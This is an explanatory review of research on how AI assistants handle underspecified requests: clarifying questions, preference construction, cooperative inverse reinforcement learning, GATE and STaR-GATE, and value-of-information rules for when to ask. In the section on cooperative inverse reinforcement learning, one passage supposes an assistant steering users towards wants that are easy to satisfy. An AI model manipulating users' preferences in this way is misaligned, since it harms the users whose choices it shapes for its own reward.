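# Clarifying questions, preference elicitation and personalisation for AI users who do not yet know what they want

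## Underspecified requests and unformed intentions

An underspecified request leaves out something that affects whether the result is good. People often make such requests of AI assistants. Somebody who types "plan me a weekend in Lisbon" has not mentioned their budget, who is coming or whether they can manage steep hills, but an assistant built on a large language model (a program that learns from huge amounts of text to produce more of it) will often write a full itinerary anyway. Some researchers train the assistant to ask clarifying questions before or during the task. Others have it infer the user's tastes from past choices, a profile or stored conversations, which they call personalisation. A newer line of work changes the training so that it rewards the model for how a whole conversation turns out. Much of this falls under preference elicitation, which means finding out preferences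 that a person is presumed to have. Some users have not yet made up their minds, so they have no preference for a question to uncover.

### Why assistants answer first

Assistants produce the instant itinerary partly because of how developers train them to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the basic method. People write good answers to a sample of requests, and the model learns to imitate them. The model then produces several answers to the same request, and human raters rank them. Developers use these rankings to train a separate program, the reward model, to give each answer a score *r*. For a request *x*, a preferred answer *y*₁ and a rejected answer *y*₂, this training minimises −log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂)), where σ is the logistic function, which turns the difference between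 the scores into a predicted probability that the rater prefers *y*₁. The further *y*₁ outscores *y*₂, the higher this probability. Finally, developers train the assistant on further requests to increase its reward, which is the score the reward model gives its answers.

Raters in this scheme judge one reply at a time. An itinerary therefore has an advantage over the question "What is your budget?" because it gives the rater more to assess. The benefit of the question appears only in the following turn, which the rater never sees. The rater usually didn't write the request either, so an itinerary based on a wrong guess about the budget can look as good as one based on a right guess. The mathematics allows a question to score highly, and a developer could tell raters to look for good ones, but this takes deliberate effort because the format favours answers. Developers have added a great deal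 to the recipe since 2022, including training on tasks where a program checks the result, but that kind of check also requires someone to decide beforehand what counts as correct.

### Three reasons for leaving something out

The traveller may know the budget perfectly well and simply not have mentioned it. One question settles the matter.

Or the traveller may know what they want but lack the words for it. *How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026), a review of 198 papers on interactive AI systems, gives the example of a parent who wants an alert when a toddler is "getting into mischief". The parent knows what counts as mischief but may be unable to state the criteria. The review cites the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "we can know more than we can tell". Asking this parent for a better description will not help much. Some systems accept an example or an annotated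 picture instead, or offer a short list to pick from, since people often recognise an answer more easily than they can state it. Both the parent and the traveller with the unmentioned budget have a *hidden intention*, one that the user already has but has not stated.

By contrast, a traveller who has not decided whether to spend the weekend resting or sightseeing has an *unformed intention*. Users could not state such an intention even if asked, because it is not yet settled. The review's example is a designer who arranges sketches and images on a canvas to discover what the design should be.

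Ram and colleagues distinguish unformed intentions from indifference, though the two can look alike from the outside. A user who does not care about a detail will be content with any reasonable choice, so the assistant can pick a default. By the definition above, nothing that matters is missing. A user with an unformed intention, if shown some alternatives, would accept some and reject others, and would form the missing requirement in the process.

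Follow-up questions can therefore serve quite different purposes even when the interface is the same. Ram and colleagues found that designers mostly have the system generate alternatives when they expect the user's intention to be open, and propose an interpretation for the user to confirm or correct when they expect it to be hidden. This finding describes designs rather than users, because the reviewers coded what each system presupposes; nobody can determine a user's state of mind from a paper about an interface. They also limited their review to open-ended work such as writing, coding and design, where one would expect more undecided users than in booking a train. Even so, they concluded that designers usually build systems to work out how to express an outcome, "rather than whether that outcome has been formed in the first place". Other researchers have since used this criticism as the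 starting point for a design proposal.

### The Henderson account

In *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, Abbaschian (2026) offers a test for telling an unformed intention from a badly worded one, along with an invented example. A manager asks for somebody to look into the Henderson account before Friday, and a colleague writes an analysis of the risks. The manager can tell that this is wrong but not what would have been right. Over two more rounds, the request becomes a call to the client and finally a brief summary to take into a meeting.

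The test is whether any single wording of the original request would have worked. None would have worked for the manager, who did not yet have a message to convey. Abbaschian contrasts this with the Tenerife air disaster of 1977, in which a captain radioed that his aircraft was now at takeoff. He meant that the takeoff roll had begun, but the controller understood that the aircraft was standing at the takeoff position, and 583 people died in the collision that followed. The captain knew what he meant, and different wording would have conveyed it.

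Abbaschian suggests the entropy *H*(*M* | *G*, *W*, *c*) as one possible measure of an unformed intention, where *M* is the intended meaning, *G* the speaker's goal, *W* the speaker's picture of the world and *c* the context. Entropy is the average uncertainty in a distribution. It is zero if a single meaning has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads over more meanings. When an intention is hidden, the speaker's own entropy is close to zero and only the listener is uncertain, so the speaker can resolve the uncertainty by answering a question. The speaker's entropy is itself high when the intention is unformed, and questions cannot draw out a meaning the speaker does not have.

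Evidence that people speak before they have settled what they mean comes mostly from research on conversation. Abbaschian reports from a survey of ten languages that the typical gap between turns is between zero and 300 milliseconds, while planning even a one-word utterance takes at least 600, so speakers must start preparing before the other person has finished. This evidence is weaker for AI assistants, since somebody typing a request can take as long as they like. The Henderson case is also invented, because, as Abbaschian explains, a real one would need evidence that the meaning was unsettled at the moment of speaking, and an observer can only infer that from what the speaker does later.

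The inference is also flawed because we would expect repeated revision and an inability to say what one meant from someone with a settled intention and no words for it, like the parent with the mischievous toddler. The manager, after all, knew at once that the risk analysis was wrong. Consistency would be a better sign. Someone who has an intention and lacks only the words should give the same verdict on the same options however the question is put. If the verdict changes with the form of the question, it is harder to argue that the question merely uncovered an existing intention. Psychologists have tested many times whether people's verdicts change in this way.

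### Preferences that form under questioning

Fischhoff, in *Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?* (1991), described a range of possible views. At one extreme, people have a definite value ready for any question an interviewer might ask. At the other, they must work out each new answer from a few basic values. The first view is more plausible for familiar matters that people have had reason and time to think about. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), argued that for complex and perhaps unfamiliar choices, such as jobs, homes or surgical treatments, people build their preferences on the spot rather than reading them off a "master list". For instance, they may start from a salient number and adjust it, or go with whichever option is better on the most important feature. Forming a preference while considering questions, options or explanations is called *preference construction*.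 Bettman, Luce and Payne, in *Constructive Consumer Choice Processes* (1998), connected it to limited mental capacity and to the several goals people bring to a choice. People want to choose accurately, but also to save effort, avoid unpleasant feelings and be able to justify their decision.

The classic evidence is an experiment with bets. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave 173 male students pairs of bets with nearly equal average winnings. One bet in each pair was safe and the other was a long shot. A typical pair was:

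- Safe bet: a 99% chance of winning 4 dollars and a 1% chance of losing 1 dollar (average winnings 3.95 dollars).
- Long shot: a 33% chance of winning 16 dollars and a 67% chance of losing 2 dollars (average winnings 3.94 dollars).

The students first chose the bet in each pair that they would rather play. After about an hour of other work they saw the bets singly, imagined owning a ticket for each, and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. If choices and prices both report one underlying ranking, the bet that a student chose should also get the higher price. Across all pairs and students, the answers fell out as follows:

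| | Higher price for the safe bet | Higher price for the long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safe bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the long shot | 3.1% | 45.9% |

Students chose the safe bet about half the time, and in five of every six such cases they then put a higher price on the bet they had turned down. Of the 173 students, 127 did so every time they chose the safe bet. Carelessness does not explain this. If students had one ranking and merely made slips, they should have made the opposite mismatch, choosing the riskier bet but pricing the safe one higher, about as often. Instead, the first kind was nearly fourteen times as common. Students also felt as strongly about the choices they later contradicted as about those they did not.

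Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation for the pattern was that someone naming a price starts from the amount to win and adjusts downwards, usually by too little, which inflates the price of the long shot. A choice between two bets has no such starting point, and the odds count for more. Asking for a buying price instead of a selling price made reversals less frequent but did not eliminate them. In a further experiment, 14 students played for real money and answered every question three times. The rules made it in their interest to state their true price. Six always reversed when they had chosen the safe bet, and five sometimes did.

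A transcript of one interview shows how firmly a person can hold both answers. The student had chosen a safe bet over a long shot three times out of three, yet had priced the long shot at 550 points and the safe bet at 400. Lichtenstein walked him through the consequences. He would buy the long shot from her for 550 points, swap it for the safe bet he preferred, and sell that back to her for 401. He would then be 149 points poorer, own neither bet, and be open to the same trades again. He saw the point at once, but he would not say that he would be happier playing the long shot, and he thought that cutting its price below 400 would misstate what it was worth to him. The student did have preferences, but they formed two fairly stable orderings, and the form of the question determined which one appeared.

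Slovic recounts that the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out in 1979 to discredit the relevance of preference reversals to economics, tested thirteen possible objections and still found reversals. Casino customers in Las Vegas also reversed their preferences. The effect occurs outside gambling too: when researchers asked people about cleaner air and a better computer, 41% chose the cleaner air but put a higher price on the computer. Reversals disappeared in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, but someone who asks an assistant to help plan a wedding has none of those conditions.

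### The case for preferences that already exist

The consumer researcher Itamar Simonson thought that his field had taken this too far. In *Will I Like a "Medium" Pillow?* (2008) he accepted that the wording of a question and the set of options affect what people choose, but denied that preferences are only a product of the question. He argued that people also have inherent preferences, which are dispositions to like or dislike things that exist before anyone asks and may lie dormant until the person encounters the thing in question. Without them, it is hard to explain why someone would strongly like a kind of product they had never imagined. On this view, people in experiments on construction are making difficult trade-offs between similarly appealing options, where context has the most influence, and the bets above fit that description rather well.

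*I Want It That Way* (Lawless, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI meeting scheduler that proposes times and lets the user object to them in ordinary language. It mentions a user who realises that they want a 15-minute break only after seeing more than two hours of back-to-back meetings. Lawless and colleagues take their user study as confirmation that people construct preferences while they evaluate suggestions. Simonson could answer that the user already disliked long unbroken stretches and became aware of it on seeing the calendar. Both accounts predict that a questionnaire at the start would have missed the break. They differ on what would have happened if the scheduler had shown different suggestions. On Simonson's view, the user should eventually have arrived at the same break. If preferences are entirely constructed, the user might have ended up wanting something else,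 and the scheduler's designer would have influenced what that was. This one example is not enough to show which account is right. Both processes probably occur, with more construction where the task is unfamiliar and the trade-offs are hard.

### The opposite assumption, stated formally

Much technical work on learning what people want assumes that the user already knows. The clearest statement of this assumption is *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues (2016), which sets up a game between a human and a machine. At each step the world is in some state *s*, the human takes an action *h* and the machine takes an action *m*. Both then receive the same reward, *R*(*s*, *h*, *m*; θ), where θ stands for what the human cares about. The value of θ is drawn at random before the game begins, and only the human sees it. Both players try to maximise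 the expected sum of rewards over time, with later rewards counting for somewhat less.

The machine starts with a belief *b*(θ), a probability for each thing that the human might want. Whenever the human takes an action *h*, the machine multiplies *b*(θ) by the probability that a human with that θ would have done *h*, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. The answer to a clarifying question is an informative action, so the machine should ask whenever the answer is likely to improve its later choices enough to justify the time the question takes. The human also has a reason to teach, because acting in a way that reveals θ may serve them better than simply getting on with the task. This is a good model for the traveller with the unmentioned budget. It also gives a machine a principled reason to defer to people about what they want, which drew many safety researchers to it.

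The traveller who has not chosen between rest and sightseeing has no such θ. One could let θ change during the game, so that its next value depends partly on the machine's last action *m*, but then a question can change θ as well as reveal it. A machine rewarded for satisfying whatever the user ends up wanting would have an incentive to steer the user towards wants that are easy to satisfy. A model of this kind therefore needs a further standard for what counts as a good change of mind. The same problem arises for the formal model of intent discovery behind DiscoverLLM, a later training method.

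When assessing a method that claims to help users who have left something out, it helps to know who holds the target, meaning the fixed result or list of requirements used to score the assistant. The holder may be the user, the designer of a test, or a simulated user, which is a language model playing the user's part. It also matters whether the target became fixed before the first message or during the conversation, and what the user can say about it when the assistant asks. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the human holds the target from the start and can act on it. When the manager asked about the Henderson account, nobody held a target, and the manager could say only that the first attempt was wrong.

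## GATE and STaR-GATE: asking people what they prefer

The simplest way to get a language model to ask questions before it answers is to tell it to. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, measured what people gain from this and called the approach generative active task elicitation, or GATE. Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024), in *STaR-GATE*, trained a small model to ask better questions, using other language models in place of the user. Both papers used GPT-4 and weaker models, so their scores can't be used to judge current assistants, but researchers still build on their designs and their view of the user.

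### Five minutes of questions

Li and colleagues represent a user's preferences as a function *f*, which might, for example, map each article to whether the user thinks it is worth reading. The system questions the user, keeps the transcript as a specification *s*, and builds a predictor *f̂*(*s*) of the user's decisions. The aim is to minimise the average of α·*C*(*s*) + β·*A*(*f*, *f̂*(*s*)), where *C* is the effort the user spends, *A* is the distance between predicted and real decisions, and α and β are their weights. Someone who likes tennis articles may follow professional tournaments or may want a better serve, and one question that is easy to answer can show which.

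In the experiments GPT-4 did both jobs, with no extra training. It received a description of the subject and the conversation so far, along with an instruction to produce the most informative question it could while keeping it "bite-sized". Li and colleagues tried three forms of question:

- Open questions, such as what the person does in their free time and why it appeals to them.
- Yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person enjoys articles about health and wellness.
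- Invented examples to judge, such as a made-up article on fusion cuisine. In the other tasks these were edge cases, which test where a person draws the line.

GPT-4 then read the transcript and estimated the probability that this person would say yes to each of a set of new items.

Li and colleagues preregistered the experiments, filing their plan before they collected data. Their 388 participants came from the recruitment platform Prolific and, for one task, from university computer science programmes. Each spent up to five minutes on one method and one subject, and then judged the new items, which were 16 articles, 28 situations in which somebody might steal a loaf of bread, or 54 strings of text that might be valid email addresses. For comparison, some participants instead wrote a paragraph describing their preferences. In the article task, others labelled real articles, which the system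 picked at random or from 15 clusters in turn for variety.

A method's score depended on the probability GPT-4 assigned to the person's actual answer. If GPT-4 assigned 0.8 to "yes", this probability was 0.8 when the person said yes and 0.2 when they said no. For each minute of the conversation, Li and colleagues measured how far it had risen above the probability GPT-4 assigned without any conversation. They then took the area under the curve, so a method that improved GPT-4's predictions quickly scored higher than one that reached the same level late.

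Li, Tamkin and colleagues first reported that GATE did better than the written paragraph in seven of ten settings. Their peer-reviewed version (2025) puts more weight on the open questions, which beat every alternative in the article and email-address tasks and matched the written paragraph in the stolen-bread task. Participants generally found answering questions no more mentally demanding than writing a paragraph, and yes-or-no questions were among the easiest. In the email task, GPT-4 predicted slightly better without the written paragraphs than with them. One participant wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk and later accepted one that ended in .edu.

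Much of GATE's advantage was speed. When Li and colleagues compared only the final predictions after five minutes, the methods ranked similarly, but some differences were no longer statistically significant. They concluded that questioning leads to good predictions sooner but then stagnates. Prompting also gave them little control over the questions. When they used Mixtral, an open model, as the questioner, one participant mentioned loving post-apocalyptic fiction, and more than ten turns later the questions were still about it. The participant asked to talk about running instead, and Mixtral asked about articles on how running builds resilience in post-apocalyptic scenarios.

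### Training a model to ask

Andukuri and colleagues wanted a model to learn which questions are worth asking. They cite earlier evidence that models trained on human ratings tend to ask fewer follow-up questions, as expected when raters judge single replies. They chose not to select each question by its expected benefit, because an existing system that did this could ask only for comparisons over a fixed set of features. Instead, they adapted the Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR), in which a model attempts many problems and then trains on its own reasoning from the attempts that reached the correct answer. Clarifying questions have no answer key, so the researchers had to build a substitute for one.

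Their substitute involves three models. The *questioner*, Mistral 7B, is the model in training, and it sees only the user's request. The *role-player*, Mixtral, is a simulated user that answers questions from a written persona, which is a biography of a few sentences. The *oracle*, GPT-4, reads the persona and the request, and writes a personalised answer without any conversation. If *t* is the request, *s* the conversation and *g* the oracle's answer, the reward is

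log *p*(*g* | *t*, *s*),

where *p* is the probability that the original questioner, before any of this training, would have produced *g* after reading *t* and *s*. A language model gives a probability to each successive word, and the logarithm of the whole is the sum of the logarithms for the words.

One persona, Zara, is an astrophysicist at a research facility in the Andes who sails to relax. She asks for help preparing for a job interview. The oracle tells her to review her latest research, check her internet connection and find a calming routine, just as sailing calms her. This answer is more predictable once the conversation has revealed her work and her sailing, so questions that reveal them earn a higher reward. The model that computes the answer's probability never changes, so the questioner can raise its reward only through the conversation.

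In each round of training, Andukuri and colleagues simulated ten conversations of up to three questions for every pairing of request and persona, and kept the highest-reward conversation for each pairing. They trained the original model further on the questions in these conversations, leaving out the user's replies so that it would not learn to imitate users. The resulting model produced the conversations for the next round.

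STaR-GATE also trained the questioner on its own final answers. Without this step, the model lost the ability to answer and responded to Zara's replies with more questions. Training it on the oracle's answers instead taught it to refer to facts it had not been given. One such model advised Zara to rehearse with her "pet python, Nimbus", which appeared in neither her persona nor the conversation.

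Andukuri and colleagues split 550 everyday requests and 110 personas into two training sets, each pairing 250 requests with 50 personas, and a test set pairing 50 requests with 10 personas. After two rounds of training, GPT-4 as judge preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's in 72% of test cases, where 50% would mean no improvement. When other models played the personas, the figure peaked at 65% and 62%.

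Better questions account for only part of this. In another test, the original model wrote the final answers from the trained model's conversations. Its win rate peaked at 57% and was back at 50% after the third round, so much of the improvement came from learning to use the user's replies. GPT-4 also wrote the personas, the reference answers and the verdicts, so the 72% measures agreement with GPT-4's idea of a personalised reply. In its interview advice, the oracle told Zara to expect surprises, "much like the enigmatic letters you've been receiving", a reference to an anonymous correspondent in her biography, which a real astrophysicist might find odd.

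STaR-GATE learns only from its best conversations. *TO-GATE* (Dou and Liu, 2025) takes the best and worst of ten conversations and trains the questioner to make the best more probable and the worst less probable, relative to a reference copy of itself. The loss has the same form as the one used to train a reward model, −log σ(difference), but here the difference is between the changes in the model's probability for the two conversations. The final answer also has its own term in the loss. In Dou and Liu's tests, TO-GATE beat the untrained model 83% of the time, compared with 74% for STaR-GATE.

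Both figures are averages over two orders of presentation, and the order made a large difference. GPT-4 preferred STaR-GATE's answer in 82% of cases in one order and in 66% in the other.

Other methods have since trained models towards a good outcome for the whole conversation rather than towards the oracle's answer, and a few have replaced the simulated user with one who cannot answer everything. Dou and Liu kept a user who can, and their problem definition assumes that the oracle and the role-player "know everything about the users". In the abstract of the published version, they describe people's preferences as "often unconsciously veiled" in conversation, which implies that the preferences already exist.

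### The simulated user always has an answer

The prompt for STaR-GATE's role-player describes a human who needs help with a request because they do not know the answer, but it does not allow for one who does not know what they want. GPT-4 writes both the persona and the target response before the first question, so "I don't know" is never the true answer to a question about what the user wants.

The personas are incomplete. Zara's biography, for example, contains no job application. When the questioner asked about the role, the role-player replied that she was applying to lead a team at a private institution and that she valued collaboration and a good work-life balance. It invented all of this, as its instructions to devise answers "naturally and creatively" allowed. In another conversation, from a version of the training that went wrong, it replied that the role and industry "aren't defined",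 but still listed what Zara would like to emphasise. Confidently inventing an answer does no harm in a simulation, since Zara does not exist, but a real person who does the same may get advice for a job they hadn't decided they wanted.

The reward does not encourage the questioner to notice the difference. Suppose the traveller deciding between rest and sightseeing truthfully said they had not made up their mind. This reply would make the oracle's itinerary hardly any easier to predict, so training would favour a question that drew out a settled fact instead. A good travel agent might use that turn to describe two possible weekends. But even if the traveller came to prefer one of them, the training target would still be the itinerary the oracle had already written.

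Later papers describe this limitation. *Beyond expert users* (2026) criticises earlier work for treating users as experts who have a preference about every feature from the start. *Alignment has a Fantasia Problem* (2026), which includes a small qualitative trial of STaR-GATE, says that machine learning usually treats intent as "latent but stable". Some newer designs relax only part of the assumption. *PrefDisco* (2025), a benchmark for personalised reasoning, gives the simulated user a separate set of preferences for every problem, because somebody who normally likes technical language may want plain words in a medical emergency. These preferences are still set before the model asks about them.

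Letting users answer "no preference" does not solve the problem either. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026), one of the comparison systems interviews the user and then writes a profile, with instructions to leave out anything on which the user reports no strong preference. This suits users who are indifferent, but for undecided users it leaves out what they need help with.

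These criticisms don't apply to STaR-GATE where the persona represents the user reasonably well. For example, people who want a pasta recipe usually know whether they eat meat, so a model that has learned to ask will serve them better than one that guesses.

### Considerations nobody had thought of

This criticism applies less to GATE, because its participants were real people whose preferences nobody had written down beforehand. They also reported that the questions raised issues they had not considered, more so in the tasks about stolen bread and email addresses than in the one about articles. GPT-4 asked one participant about stealing bread from a large corporation for the sake of a family. The participant replied that stealing to feed the family would probably be fine but stealing to get back at the corporation would not, although the question had not mentioned revenge. If questions can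 bring out a distinction like this, perhaps they also help people who are undecided.

Whether that is elicitation or construction depends on what the participant would have said otherwise. They may have always objected to revenge but never had reason to say so, in which case the question helped them notice the objection sooner. Or the mention of a corporation may have brought revenge to mind, and they may have formed the distinction as they typed. In the article task, participants rated how well their written paragraphs covered their preferences at 5.3 out of 7 before seeing the test articles and 3.9 afterwards. They had clearly left things out, but here too, the articles could have reminded them of old tastes or prompted new ones.

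GATE's score can be just as high when a question creates a preference as when it uncovers one, because the target is the judgements participants make after the conversation. Li and colleagues were aware of this risk and compared participants whom the model had questioned with those who had written a paragraph. On each test item, about the same share of both groups said yes.

This is good evidence against a strong push in one direction, such as GPT-4 persuading everyone to tolerate theft. It is weaker evidence that nobody's preferences changed. Individuals could have shifted in opposite directions without changing the totals, and the people who wrote paragraphs had also just spent several minutes thinking about the subject, so their preferences may have changed too. Nobody went through both methods. A stricter test would give the same person open questions on one occasion and invented cases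 on another, then compare the verdicts. This would test what Slovic calls procedure invariance, which the students violated with their bets.

*DimSteer* (2026), which describes a writing tool with automatically generated style controls, takes an intermediate position. It suggests that writers may not know in advance that they want a message to be warmer or less deferential, but "may recognize that preference" once a control for it appears. This argument combines Slovic's view with the design principle of recognition over recall. The two are less compatible than they seem, because people can only recognise a preference they already had. As with the meeting scheduler, one would have to offer different controls to find out whether the writer had recognised a preference or formed one.

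In *When and How to Ask* (2026), a study of conversational recommendation, participants chose between possible system replies in eight scenarios. They tended to favour questions about attributes while they were still exploring, and specific items once their preferences had become clearer. This suggests that undecided people may not do better with concrete examples than with abstract questions, but participants were choosing the replies they liked, which may differ from the ones that would have helped them decide.

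### When people misjudge their own reasons

People with a settled preference can also give a wrong answer if they are mistaken about what drives it. Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, asked 50 people who regularly handle work email to imagine themselves as a project manager at a large technology company. The researchers invented 16 email requests covering every combination of four features: urgent or not, laborious or quick to answer, from a more or less important sender, and routine or novel. Each participant saw 15 pairs, picked the email for which they would rather have an AI draft, and gave a reason. At the end, they ranked the four features by importance.

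Lai and colleagues used the 750 choices to estimate how strongly each email attracted requests for help. This strength correlated with the effort of writing a reply at 0.597 and with urgency at about zero. Yet participants ranked urgency first, with an average rank of 2.06, and effort second, at 2.18. They mentioned urgency in 20% of the reasons they gave straight after choosing and in 66% of their accounts at the end, although each of those later accounts also covered nearly three times as many topics.

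The researchers then turned both kinds of evidence into simple rules for predicting which email a participant would choose:

| Rule | Urgency | Effort | Sender | Routine or novel | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 58.9% |
| Weights from the stated ranking | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 57.7% |
| Weights from the choices | 0% | 55% | 22.5% | 22.5% | 61.3% |

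The rule based on what people said about themselves did worse than one that ignored them. Lai and colleagues call this a "complete preference inversion", which is too strong, because participants ranked effort second, only 0.12 of a rank behind urgency. The survey also listed the features in the same order as the stated weights, with urgency at the top, which may have influenced the ranking. The third rule also has an unfair advantage, because its weights came from the same choices it then predicted, and the paper describes no separate test for it. However, the researchers tested a machine-learning model on choices left out of its training data, and it got 60.5% right, significantly better than the stated ranking. The gap is therefore probably real, at about three percentage points.

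Participants may also have been less wrong about urgency than the average effect of zero suggests. Among urgent emails, they wanted help more with routine ones than with novel ones. Urgency could matter to people but have no effect on average if it makes them want a draft in some cases and avoid one in others. The study was too small to establish this, as the interactions between features were not statistically significant.

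Methods that depend on self-report can demand less of users by having them judge an invented example instead of stating a general rule about themselves. The settings question "When would you like help?" requires such a rule, as did the email paragraph from the participant who then accepted the .edu address. But open questions also require people to describe themselves, and they were GATE's most successful form, so self-description can work well enough for subjects such as reading habits.

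Lai and colleagues recommend learning from behaviour instead, such as which suggestions people accept and how long they hesitate. But their evidence comes from choices between made-up emails in a hypothetical job, and Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiments with students showed that choices can depend on the form of the question as much as prices do. More modestly, the assistant could check a user's stated rule against one or two concrete cases before relying on it. STaR-GATE does little to teach a questioner to do this, because the role-player and the oracle work from the same persona, so the simulated user's account of their preferences always matches the preferences the oracle uses.

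## Choosing questions by the value of the answer

GATE and STaR-GATE are designed to start by asking questions, but an ordinary assistant first has to decide whether a request needs one. The simplest rule is to ask whenever the request is ambiguous. A better rule is to weigh how much the answer would improve the response against the effort the user spends giving it. Researchers have recently turned this second rule into a training method and tested the result with people.

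### Noticing ambiguity and answering anyway

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2022) used the first rule in *CLAM*. They removed information from trivia questions, so that "Where in England was Dame Judi Dench born?" became "Where in England was she born?" Given a few labelled examples, a version of GPT-3 estimated the probability that a new question was ambiguous. If the probability was high, they prompted it to write a clarifying question. A language model given the original wording replied on the user's behalf, and GPT-3 then answered the trivia question.

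On an equal mix of clear and ambiguous questions, GPT-3 scored 34% by itself and 37.5% when instructed to ask about anything ambiguous, an instruction it rarely followed. CLAM raised the score to 54%. These scores deduct a fifth of the credit for a correct answer if the model asked about a question that was already clear, a figure Kuhn and colleagues call arbitrary. Asking about every question scored 48%. Without the deduction, it scored 53.5% and CLAM scored 55%, so detecting ambiguity added little accuracy. It mainly spared users some pointless questions, and how much that matters depends on how heavily one penalises them.

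Later models still seldom ask clarifying questions. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. When asked to judge whether each question was ambiguous, most models correctly flagged 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. When asked to answer the same questions, they typically did so more than 95% of the time, and the highest rate of asking for clarification was only about 5% of ambiguous questions. They asked even less when given relevant Wikipedia passages. The contrast is a little weaker than it looks, because the second task called for answers and many models also flagged clear questions as ambiguous when judging them.

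Su and Cardie tested models of the GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 generation. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, found the same habit in newer models and with everyday requests. They removed information from complete requests that people had sent to a commercial assistant. A request to summarise an article in five bullet points about its economic implications became "Help me work on this article". GPT-5.4 asked a question first for 11% of these vaguest requests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 8% and Gemini 3.1 Pro for 4%. Stronger models have come out since, but larger models had no consistent advantage in this test. A prompt that encouraged questions raised the rate for another model, Qwen3.5-27B, from 2% to 47%. However, the model then also asked about 43% of the complete requests, so the prompt did little to help it tell which requests needed a question.

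A missing detail matters more when an assistant works for a long time before it replies. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied deep research agents, which run a series of searches and write a long report with citations. To learn what people leave out, they collected 203 cases in which three junior researchers had rewritten a question after an unsatisfactory report. In 176 of them, the final version of the question added information. The additions included limits on scope, such as a period or place (45%), precise terminology (37%) and preferences about the answer (33%).

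Wen and colleagues then had a language model remove this kind of information from benchmark questions, and sorted the agents' responses into three categories. An agent could answer without noticing the gap (*unaware*), state an assumption and carry on (*assume*), or ask a clarifying question (*ask*). These are the results for 499 questions from one benchmark, ResearchQA, with all such information removed. Scores run from 0 to 1 and measure how well a report met the requirements of the complete question.

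| Agent | Unaware | Assume | Ask | Score with complete question | Score with stripped question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 87.2% | 12.6% | 0.2% | 0.79 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 74.3% | 7.6% | 18.1% | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| Tongyi-DR | 92.8% | 6.0% | 1.2% | 0.84 | 0.33 |

On two other benchmarks, the agents were unaware in 48–86% of cases and asked in at most 13%. Their citations were about as accurate as before, so a reader would have little reason to suspect a problem. One question was about an inhaled drug for bleeding after a tonsillectomy. Without the mention of surgery, DR Tulu wrote largely about patients who cough up blood, and its score halved.

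Stating an assumption did not help. In three of four comparisons, reports that stated one lost more points than those from unaware agents, perhaps because agents state assumptions when the gap is hardest to fill. The scoring is also harsh because it penalises a sensible report on a broad question for missing the narrower question, which the agent never saw. Some of the junior researchers may also have discovered what they wanted by reading the first report. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that users may not yet understand their own information needs, but a pair of questions cannot show whether the researcher had the added detail in mind from the start.

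Simply telling a model to ask more questions creates other problems. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 answer ambiguous factual questions for a simulated user who corrects wrong assumptions. Instructing the model to ask about any ambiguity reduced wrong assumptions from 0.81 to 0.28 per conversation, but it raised repeated questions from 0.12 to 1.83 and more than doubled the length of conversations. Accuracy fell from 63% to 60%, and the share of conversations without a wrong assumption or a repeated or irrelevant question fell from 32% to 25%. Refining the instruction on examples of both wrong assumptions and poor questions raised that share to 39%, which suggests that a model needs guidance on which ambiguities are worth asking about.

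### What an answer is worth

Decision theory has a standard way to price information, and M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, apply it to clarifying questions. The value of asking a question *a* after a conversation *h* is

*V*(*a* | *h*) = E[ max E[*U*(*y*) | *h*, *a*, *o*] ] − max E[*U*(*y*) | *h*].

- *y* is a result the assistant could produce, such as a picture.
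- *U*(*y*) is the utility of that result to this user, meaning how good it is for them.
- *o* is the user's answer to the question.
- E stands for an average over whatever the assistant does not know. The outermost E averages over the answers the user might give.
- "max" means that the assistant picks the result with the highest expected utility.

The first half of the formula is what the assistant can expect if it hears the answer before choosing, and the second half is the best it can expect if it acts now. A question has value only if at least one possible answer would change what the assistant produces. M R and colleagues use the example of a user who requests a picture of a family having breakfast. The assistant could ask what the family is eating or what kind of wood the table is made of, and it would learn something new from either answer. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue,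 the wood probably matters more.

Suppose somebody asks for a picture of their dog, and the assistant thinks they are equally likely to want a watercolour or a photograph. The right style has a value of 1 and the wrong one 0. If the assistant doesn't ask, the expected value is 0.5. Each question subtracts 0.1 for the user's time and effort.

| Answer to "Which style?" | Expected payoff after the answer | Value of the answer | Value after the cost |
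|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Right 80% of the time | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Random | 0.5 | 0 | −0.1 |

The assistant should ask in the first two cases and guess in the third. With this penalty for asking, asking and guessing do equally well when answers are right 60% of the time.

This rule can disagree with one that only tries to reduce uncertainty. Suppose the assistant is already 90% sure that the user wants a watercolour, and the user's answers are right 80% of the time. If the user says "photograph", the probability of watercolour drops to 69%, so the assistant should still paint a watercolour, as it would have done without asking. The question is therefore worth nothing under this rule, even though the answer would reduce uncertainty on average.

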